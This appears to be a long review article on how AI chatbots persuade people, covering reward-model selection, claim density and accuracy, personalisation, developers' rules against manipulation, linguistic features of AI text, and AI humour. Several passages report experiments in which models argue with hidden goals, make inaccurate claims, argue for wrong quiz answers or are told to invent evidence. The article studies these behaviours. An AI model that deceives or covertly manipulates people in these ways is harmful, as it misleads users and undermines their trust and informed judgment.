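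The researchers also trained the model to predict what the person would write next, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument and empathy. The researchers didn't need these predictions, but the extra training made the model less likely to memorise quirks of its training data.

In the later experiments, the reward model chose among the persuading model's drafts during live conversations, without changing the persuading model itself. Suppose a participant writes that net zero would make heating unaffordable. One draft might cite the falling cost of wind power, and another might be a question about the participant's bills. The reward model scores each draft by predicting how persuaded the participant will be in the end, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one.

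Using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates how much selection can help, because all the drafts followed the same instruction. A reward model might do better if it could choose between a draft that uses a statistic and one that tells a story.

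According to the study's summary, post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This is the relative increase for the small Llama, which shifted opinions by 5.93 points before post-training and 8.97 points after. The gains from the reward model were smaller for the large Llama (28%) and the commercial models (about 6%).

The small Llama can run on a laptop, and with the reward model it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. In the experiment, though, the reward model that scored every draft was a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. Someone who wanted to do without OpenAI would need to train an open model to do the scoring. That may well be possible, but the study didn't test it.

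### How much the number of claims explains

Most methods that made the models more persuasive also made them state more facts. Across the eight instructions, claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation) had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasiveness. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. Across all the combinations the researchers tried, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness, and 75% among commercial models.

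This is good evidence that informative conversations persuade, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and telling a model to use evidence changes more than how many claims it makes. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight instructions (its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99).

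The number of claims a model made doesn't fully explain how persuasive it was. In the third experiment, models that tried to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with the simple instruction, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models and made them 2.32 points more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of that gain, so the reward model probably also selected better claims or better wording.

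Participants' impressions support this reading. How much they felt they had learned correlated with persuasion at 0.90, at least as strongly as the count of facts did. Facts that someone already knows would raise the count without teaching them anything.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used one version of GPT-4o to extract almost 467,000 claims and another to search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed well with the software's (a correlation of 0.84). All of these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for other models.

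Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the commercial models followed the instruction to use facts and evidence. The table shows figures from the third experiment. The first figure in each cell is for the other seven instructions, and the second is for the instruction to use evidence.

| Model | Effect (points) | Claims | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
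| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

With the newer GPT-4o, a listener heard roughly 17 accurate claims instead of 7, and roughly 11 inaccurate ones instead of 2. Grok-3 made the most claims and got more than half of them wrong, but was only a little more persuasive than the older GPT-4o.

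The reward model also lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Training on successful conversations raised their accuracy by nearly 5 points but did not make them more persuasive.

None of this shows that false claims persuade better than true ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts may run out of accurate ones and turn to weaker material. The researchers also told the large Llama to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. The model became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary evidence instruction, so this was a weak test of lying.

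### Everything at once

A political campaign would presumably use every method that helped. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instruction, training and personal information would be most persuasive. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction using data that excluded the conversation being predicted.

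These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

### Personal information

In 2018, the press reported claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica had swung votes by matching political messages to personal data, and many people have since worried that AI would do this better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by giving some models personal information about participants. In the first experiment, this was the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. Later they added details such as age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They also included such information in the training conversations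 and let the reward model use it to choose replies.

On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The study was large enough to detect this gain (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), but every version of the method added less than one point.

Personalisation can help only if different arguments work on different people. In an invented case with equal numbers of renters and homeowners, an argument about cost moves renters by 10 points and owners by 8, while an argument about fairness moves renters by 8 and owners by 10. Using either argument on everyone moves people by an average of 9 points, and giving each group the argument that works better on it raises the average to 10. If the mismatched arguments moved people by only 2 points, matching would raise the average from 6 to 10. The small gain in the study suggests that people's reactions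 to the arguments were fairly similar.

Another reason to expect a small gain from personal information is that a chatbot without it can still respond to what the person writes over several turns. Much of what a model could use about someone's view of net zero would come up in the conversation anyway.

### The contrary result from Salvi and colleagues

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In half the conditions, one side received basic demographic information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, people had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than people who debated a human. Without it, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and could have been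 due to chance (p = 0.31). Noels and colleagues report that human debaters gained nothing from the same information.

The 81.7% is also a relative increase, and it applies to odds. If 40 out of 100 people move towards a human opponent's view, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.7% gives 1.21, or about 55 people out of 100.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model that had personal information with the same model without it. The 81.7% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal information with human debaters, so it combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 has over people without it. GPT-4's lead over people was statistically significant with the information and not significant without it, but this doesn't establish that the information made a difference.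 Establishing that requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information.

The smaller experiment could make that comparison only roughly. It spread 820 people over four conditions, so comparing two conditions involves about 400 people. In the third experiment of the *Science* study, a comparison of nearly 9,000 people had a margin of error of about ±0.65 points. On the same opinion scale, the margin for 400 people would be about ±3 points, several times the average gain the larger study found. The personal data may therefore have helped GPT-4 a lot, a little or hardly at all.

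The setting could also matter. Salvi's participants debated an opponent, while the British participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal. Knowing an opponent's background may help more in a debate. The larger study still gives the better estimate of how much personal information adds on average.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other research on personalisation is divided. In an experiment described by Noels and colleagues, GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive on average when it tailored them to as many as nine personal attributes. Jones and Bergen cite more favourable results from tailoring to psychological traits, including a study that used GPT-3.5 to match adverts to people's openness to new experiences. Few of the results can be pooled, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that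 had explicitly tested personalisation.

The choice of comparison can also make personalisation look better than it is. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared charity appeals matched to the type of person reading them, mismatched appeals and generic ones. Mismatched appeals raised the least money in both experiments, but matched appeals beat generic ones in only one. Comparing only matched and mismatched appeals would have shown a benefit both times, though in one experiment the whole difference came from the harm done by a bad match.

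All of these experiments used information that a stranger could collect in a few minutes. *Personalized to Persuade* points out that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now store what a user tells them and use it in later conversations. What a user confides over months might be a far better guide than age and party to which arguments will persuade them. Confiding in an assistant may also affect how far the user trusts it, which a single conversation with a new chatbot can't show.

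### What developers' rules say

Developers also use prompts and post-training to limit persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave and use them in training. Neither bans all persuasion. A chatbot that could never argue for anything would be useless for practising a debate or drafting a letter to a landlord.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models in the company's own products and those it supplies to other developers. One of its rules is not to "facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". The spec allows general political persuasion for a broad audience but not manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists the rule among those in the February 2025 version.

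The *Science* study suggests that this rule leaves out the more effective methods. Personal targeting added less than half a point, while an instruction to use lots of evidence added more than two and needed no information about the listener. A model that complied with the rule could therefore be nearly as persuasive as one that didn't. There are still other reasons to restrict targeting, such as protecting privacy and preventing campaigns from telling different groups different things.

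The experiments also give some evidence of how well models followed the rule. The third experiment included the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, released after OpenAI published the rule. In half the conversations, the researchers supplied the participant's age, party and political views along with the instruction to persuade, and the models followed the instruction. Whether they broke the rule depends on whether an argument from evidence, with a hidden purpose and some false claims, counts as manipulation.

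Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's models should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. As a test, they suggest that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Claude may write a one-sided essay at a user's request, since the user knows it is one-sided. The persuaders in the *Science* study would have trouble passing this test because they were instructed to keep their goal secret.

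Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such rules, using other models to judge the answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its own developer's rules 84% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 79%, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In these main results, a model from the same company judged each model's answers. If both models failed to recognize the same kinds of manipulation, the score would be too high.

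### Whether safety frameworks test for persuasion

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories in which the company would rate its models. OpenAI dropped it in the April 2025 revision and said it would deal with the risk through its behaviour rules and its limits on political use. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it because it considered the ability too poorly understood.

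Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. Akbulut and colleagues showed one way to test for this in their experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, which measured manipulative cues and changes in belief separately.

A developer that tests a model only by itself can miss how persuasive it becomes when other people modify it after release. In the *Science* study, the small Llama was one of the weaker persuaders on its own, and it matched GPT-4o only after the researchers added a reward model.

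## The wording, length and certainty of machine arguments

The number of claims in a conversation explains only part of how persuasive it is. Two arguments that use the same facts can differ in length, sentence structure, tone and how sure they sound. Researchers mostly measure these features by counting words from a list or by asking a language model to mark them. Models clearly write differently from people, but it is harder to tell whether that makes them more persuasive, since a persuader who writes more usually also makes more claims.

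### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used an online quiz to study the wording of arguments and their effect. They gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each, and paid them for correct answers. Some questions, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*, had an invented wrong option. Others were true-or-false trivia or forecasts about things like share prices.

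Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a short text chat with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

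People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table shows how often the others did.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid people | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a person did. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). The lead for right answers was no longer significant after the researchers removed very easy and very hard questions.

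Claude's truthful arguments corrected about two-fifths of the answers people would have got wrong without help, while its deceptive arguments spoiled about a fifth of the answers they would have got right. Claude may still seem to have been better at misleading people than at informing them, because only about 30% of answers were wrong without help, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

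In a follow-up study, Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first study. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

### Length and sentence complexity

The researchers had told Claude to be very concise, write casually and sometimes forget punctuation. It still wrote about five times as much as people did. These are averages for the chat about one question:

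| Feature | Claude | DeepSeek | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 70 | 51 | 14 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Difficult words, as a share of all words | 26% | 28% | 18% |
| Different words, as a share of all words | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The school grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

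Claude's messages scored 4.7 grade levels higher in reading difficulty than the human persuaders' messages. Longer sentences account for about 2.2 of those grades, and longer words account for the rest. Claude's messages were still easy to read, at an eighth-grade level, and were complex only compared with hurried chat.

Any longer text has to reuse words like "the" and "is", which may be why the models look more repetitive in the last row of the table. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) used a different measure and found less word repetition in AI-written persuasive texts than in human ones. The AI texts also used fewer function words (such as "of" and "the") and fewer inversions (such as "never have I seen"). When making a text more persuasive, the AI added comparative and superlative adverbs such as "faster" and "best".

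Liu and colleagues suggest that complex language may make a persuader seem more expert. They didn't include reading difficulty when they analysed which features were associated with persuasion, so this remains a guess.

An AI can persuade people without writing more than a person would. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, AI-written charity appeals outperformed human ones overall. The AI appeals averaged about 36 words, compared with 38.7 for academically trained writers and 30.0 for lay writers.

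### Words of certainty

Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words that show how sure a speaker is. Hedges express caution ("maybe", "probably"), boosters strengthen a statement ("very", "really"), and maximizers take it to the extreme ("completely", "totally"). Here is an invented argument in two versions:

- **Hedged:** Free buses might ease the town's traffic. In one trial, passenger numbers rose by about a fifth, and perhaps some of the new passengers had left their cars at home.
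- **Assertive:** Free buses will definitely ease the town's traffic. In one trial, passenger numbers rose by a fifth, and absolutely all of the new passengers had left their cars at home.

Both versions have 30 words. The first contains three words from the researchers' list of hedges ("might", "about" and "perhaps"), or 10 per 100 words. The second contains no hedges and one maximizer, "absolutely". "Definitely" doesn't count because it isn't on the list, although the researchers give it as an example of a maximizer and Claude uses it repeatedly in their sample chats. Counting listed words also means that "about" is counted as a hedge in both "about a fifth" and "a book about buses".

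The assertive version is also a stronger claim, since "all of the new passengers" needs more evidence than "some". Making an argument sound more or less certain often alters its meaning.

In the quiz, people hedged about 40% more often than the models did. The models used more maximizers. To find out whether this helped Claude persuade, Liu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies two numbers:

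- Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did.
- Each additional maximizer per 100 words went with 10.4 points more compliance (how often quiz takers chose the assigned answer).

The product is about 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers analysed five features together, maximizers were the only one with a clear link to Claude's 7.9-point lead, accounting for 1.4 points, or 18%. Hedges and boosters made no clear difference. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but its 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could matter more than maximizers or have no effect.

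The analysis doesn't prove that maximizers persuaded anyone. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader but not the words, and a persuader may write "absolutely right" because the quiz taker has just agreed. The difference of 0.15 maximizers per 100 words was also tiny, roughly one extra maximizer in the 700 or so words Claude wrote over a whole quiz. To produce the estimated effect, that one word would have to change an answer in about one quiz out of seven. The extra maximizer is more likely part of a confident manner that the word list mostly doesn't capture.

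Other results count against a simple link between certainty and persuasion. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the later contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, words of conviction did not explain the AI's lead over champion debaters.

Models don't always sound certain. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with 75 by human experts and 75 by non-experts. It distinguished genuine hedges, which show how strong the evidence is, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds cautious, such as calling a question complex without saying what is uncertain about it. The models used genuine hedges somewhat less often than experts and more often than non-experts, but showed about twice as much performed hesitancy as either group. They left the question open at the end of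 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts.

The models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have caused some of this. Bakhshi also used a language model to label the features and didn't systematically check its labels against those of human readers. Still, the contrast with the quiz makes sense, because Claude was told to persuade people in a few lines, while the essay writers had to acknowledge a counterargument.

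### Experiments that vary length or certainty

Experimenters can avoid some problems of mediation by choosing the wording themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed participants answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o had given to factual questions, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct.

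People who read the models' ordinary explanations were bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would rate the correct answer higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, but readers got little of this information.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how certain the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34.

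People had more confidence in answers that sounded surer and in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is better evidence about length than the quiz provides, because the researchers controlled how much each person read. The test of certainty didn't isolate tone, because when GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure, it also gave reasons for doubting its answer.

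On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. When their answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the answers' reliability better, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

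In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's explanations roughly the same length but varied how persuasive they were meant to be. The 320 participants decided whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

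People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it stood alone. More persuasive wording didn't increase this further, and reliance seemed to drop again with the extreme version. Accuracy didn't improve in any group, apparently because explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often as well as right ones.

### Emotional and moral language

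Researchers commonly measure emotional language with a list that links words to emotions such as fear or trust. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) applied such a list to 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. They compared the students' own revisions with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

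The students' revisions typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%. The models added 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. They also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, often removing the student's personal voice. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by at least 31%.

In a separate experiment, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people without AI. They were also about 69% more likely to take a neutral position. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so some of these differences may come from the kind of people who chose to use it heavily. The comparison of essay revisions avoids this problem because people and models revised the same texts.

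Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test whether the changes made the essays more convincing. In the quiz, compliance was higher when messages were more positive, but Claude's messages were no more positive than people's, so a positive tone can't explain its lead. Marusich and colleagues cite other research in which prompts for emotional messages produced less persuasive text than prompts for logical reasoning.

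There is less evidence on moral language. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models engaged more deeply with moral language than people did. But in the 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to appeal to moral values made them slightly less persuasive.

### Structure and recurring figures of speech

Bakhshi also counted rhetorical devices in the essays. Models used groups of three parallel items, such as "parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded", an average of 7.1 times per essay, against 3.7 for experts. Models asked fewer rhetorical questions than experts did (2.3 against 5.6) and spread their devices more evenly through the text. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of numbered points ("Three factors drive the result…"), a common sign of explicit structure.

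Another figure of speech has become a well-known mark of AI writing. The writer rejects one description and replaces it with a better one, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences", an example from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026). In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted two related forms, "rather than" and "X, not Y", in research papers on language technology. Between 2019 and 2026, the use of "rather than" rose more than sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words.

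To see what models do on their own, the researchers gave them the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. For papers from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the human originals, 0.08 times in GPT-4o's versions and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 used it 0.75 times per 1,000 words, about ten times as often as the human originals. The habit is therefore found in newer commercial models, not in all AI writing.

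Two of the researchers read examples without knowing where they came from. One found 8% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 12%, but they found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which ones were annoying, and both had expected to dislike the newer papers. Even if only one use in ten annoys a reader, a paper with eight uses has a 57% chance of containing at least one that does (1 − 0.9⁸).

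Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the habit. Raters compare two replies at a time, and a single "X rather than Y" can make a reply look careful, but they don't see how tiresome it becomes over thousands of words. In public collections of such comparisons, both raters and reward models favoured the construction. Raters also like lists and bold text, which may be why chatbots use so much of both. But an open model, Tülu 3, used "rather than" no more often after this kind of training than before, so the explanation can't apply to every model.

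A contrast is useful when the reader might believe the rejected option, so frequency alone doesn't make a phrase bad. *Not X, but When* (2026) therefore examines whether the Mandarin version of the figure suits its context. Neither study tested whether the figure affects how persuasive an argument is.

### How the advantage shrank during the quiz

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, and repetition may have been part of the reason. On the first question, its compliance rate was about 13 points higher than the human persuaders'. That lead shrank by about one point per question, to roughly four points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead fell from about 7 points to almost nothing. The human persuaders were about as persuasive at the end as at the start.

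One of two explanations Liu and colleagues considered is that quiz takers grew tired of the models' style. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features of wording or rhetoric in Claude's conversations, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in people's. But the models wrote far more, so there was more text in which to find repetition.

The results better fit the other explanation, that people caught the AI being wrong. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no significant decline when it argued for right ones. If people had simply tired of its style, compliance should have fallen in both cases. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance was 60.5% after such an experience and 72.6% otherwise. The same pattern didn't appear with human persuaders, as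 it should have if well-informed people just resist more throughout.

People don't seem to have resisted more when they thought they were talking to a machine. About half of those with a human partner wrongly thought it was an AI, and they were no less compliant than the others, though this comparison involved few people. The persuaders in this quiz argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A chatbot that was wrong less often would give people fewer chances to catch its errors, so its influence might last longer.

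## Humour in conversational AI

Developers can make a chatbot funny by asking for humour in the prompt, just as they can make it confident or brief. A joke might help a persuader because people like speakers who amuse them, but it might also make serious advice sound less serious. Both effects depend largely on how good the jokes are.

### How a program builds a joke

Many theories of humour start from incongruity, something that doesn't fit what the listener expects. In one of them, the punch line doesn't seem to fit at first, and the listener then finds a connection that makes sense of it. The television comedy writer Joe Toplyn, in *Witscript* (2023), adds that the listener must make the connection suddenly and the incongruity must turn out to be harmless. His program, Witscript, uses this theory to reply to a person's remark with a joke.

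The original Witscript relied on wordplay. Given a remark about a flower that smells like a corpse, it picked out "flower" and "corpse" as the two nouns least likely to appear together. It then found 50 related words for each noun. Adding the original nouns made two lists of 51 words, and Witscript scored all 2,601 possible pairs on how well they sounded, with points for rhymes, matching first consonants and hard sounds such as "g" and "k". The highest-scoring pair, "garden carcass", became the punch line. A small language model trained on 36,781 late-night television jokes then worked backwards from it to fill in the preceding words.

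"Garden carcass" sounds good but doesn't mean much. A later version, which Toplyn (2023) describes in *Witscript 3*, also looks for a connection in meaning, with OpenAI's GPT-3 doing most of the work. Suppose a user mentions that the authorities have caught two loose pigs in San Antonio, Texas:

1. GPT-3 picks the two most eye-catching things in the sentence, "pigs" and "San Antonio".
2. It lists what people associate with each. Pigs suggest bacon, ham and sausage, and San Antonio suggests the River Walk and the Alamo, the city's historic fort.
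3. The program creates three possible punch lines. One uses wordplay, one comes from a method that Toplyn keeps secret, and one combines an item from each list, in this case "Alamo Sausage".
4. GPT-3 writes a sentence leading up to each punch line.
5. It chooses the version that seems funniest: "They were taken to the Alamo Sausage Company."

A listener expects the pigs to go to a shelter or back to their farm. A sausage company doesn't seem to fit until the listener remembers that most pigs are slaughtered for meat. Every step produces a result that a person can read, so someone who finds the joke weak can check whether the fault lies in the associations, the punch line or the sentence before it.

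Most people who want a joke from a chatbot ask for one. The model then writes it word by word, like any other text, and the user doesn't see where the idea came from. Toplyn compared replies from Witscript 3 with replies from GPT-3 when given a short prompt to be funny and respond to the remark. Fifteen online raters judged the replies to 13 remarks and considered 44.1% of Witscript 3's replies to be jokes, compared with 33.8% of those from the short prompt.

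Toplyn concludes that a model works better with a joke-writing procedure than without one. Thirteen remarks and a single prompt are weak evidence for this, and GPT-3 is now very old. Many of its plain replies weren't attempts at a joke. When a user claimed that the White House has twin buildings in Ireland and France, GPT-3 explained that it is a popular tourist destination. Witscript 3 replied that this must be where they had been hiding the other presidents. Some of the gap may therefore exist only because GPT-3 was bad at following the instruction to be funny.

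### Tests against amateurs and professionals

*How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) describes two tests of ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. In the first, 105 Americans answered nine comic prompts, such as inventing a lesser-known room in the White House or telling a friend honestly how badly she sings. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of all the answers on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT had written them.

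ChatGPT's jokes received an average rating of 2.63, compared with 2.20 for jokes written by people. ChatGPT did best at insults, where it beat 87% of the human writers. However, these writers earned only $2.58 for nine jokes, so they had little reason to polish them.

The second test compared ChatGPT with professionals. Gorenz and Schwarz showed it 50 local-news headlines from the American satirical publication *The Onion* and asked for 20 more in the same style. On the same scale, 217 students gave the professional headlines an average of 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). More students preferred the professional headlines (48.8%) than ChatGPT's (36.9%), but the top-rated headline was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

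ChatGPT had 50 professional examples to imitate, so the test doesn't show that it could have invented the style itself. All four average ratings for the jokes were below the middle of the scale.

Jokes are meant to make people laugh, so ratings on a screen are also an odd way to measure them. A later test compared Witscript's jokes with those of a writer for an American late-night show, in front of two live audiences in North Hollywood. The program and the writer both supplied jokes on the same eight news topics. In each set, a comedian told four jokes from each source without knowing which were which. The two sources swapped topics for the second set. Researchers measured the total laughter for each joke by adding up the laughter's loudness over time.

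| Set | Audience | Average laughter, Witscript | Average laughter, human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 people | 106 | 104 |
| Second | 15 people | 66 | 99 |

One of Witscript's jokes got the biggest laugh of the first set. Neither difference in the table was statistically significant, but with four jokes on each side, only a huge difference would have been. Witscript could be as good as the human writer or much worse. Its inventor also chose which of its jokes to submit. This was fair, because the human writer chose from their own drafts too, but it means that an experienced comedy writer selected the program's jokes.

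### Good averages and great jokes

In another test, AI did better on average but people seemed to make the best jokes. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) asked people to write captions for popular meme images, alone or with help from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote captions on its own. The researchers then had 98 people rate 150 memes from each group on how funny, creative and shareable they were.

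Wu and colleagues found that memes made by GPT-4o alone were the funniest and most creative on average. Its lead came mostly from memes about work, and there were no significant differences for sport or food. People who had GPT-4o's help came up with more ideas than those working alone, but their memes were no funnier. People working alone made most of the four funniest memes.

Both results can be true if the human memes vary more. Here is an invented example with five memes from each source:

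| Source | Ratings | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.2 | 6 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned the kinds of humour that were most common in its training data, which most people find at least mildly funny. A person is more likely to draw on their own experience, which many readers may not find funny but others may love. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

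The evidence about the best memes is much weaker than that about the averages. Each meme received only about 11 ratings, so which of the 450 rank highest depends partly on luck. Even if all three groups were equally good, people working alone would make at least three of the top four memes about one time in nine. In the *Onion* test, ChatGPT wrote two of the top four headlines.

Whether the average or the best joke matters more depends on the use. A chatbot that jokes in the middle of a conversation needs jokes that are good on average, because the user sees every one. A comedy writer can ask for 20 jokes and throw away 19, as long as they can recognise the good one.

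### Whether models know what is funny

Witscript 3 left that choice to GPT-3. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir tested newer models. In March 2026, they asked seven OpenAI models to rate how funny a typical American adult would find each of 80 short texts, from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). They then measured how closely the ratings agreed with those of professional joke writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.74, and the small GPT-5-nano scored lowest, at 0.29.

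The seven professionals didn't agree very well. They all gave the same rating to only 20% of the texts, and the strictest gave an average rating of 0.35, while the most generous gave 1.74. Toplyn and Amir based the final ratings on the three who had spread their scores most evenly.

A score of 0.74 is less impressive than it looks because Witscript wrote the jokes, while ChatGPT wrote the unfunny texts after being told to continue a story in an ordinary way. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which texts were meant to be funny. The professionals gave about 25% of the texts a 0, 20% a 1, 20% a 2 and 35% a 3. If the zeros were exactly ChatGPT's texts, a judge that gave those texts 0 and every joke 2 would score 0.75 without distinguishing good jokes from bad ones.

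Choosing between two real jokes is harder. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of them, when 25% would be expected by chance. A model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, but that consensus was weak because the three people disagreed so often.

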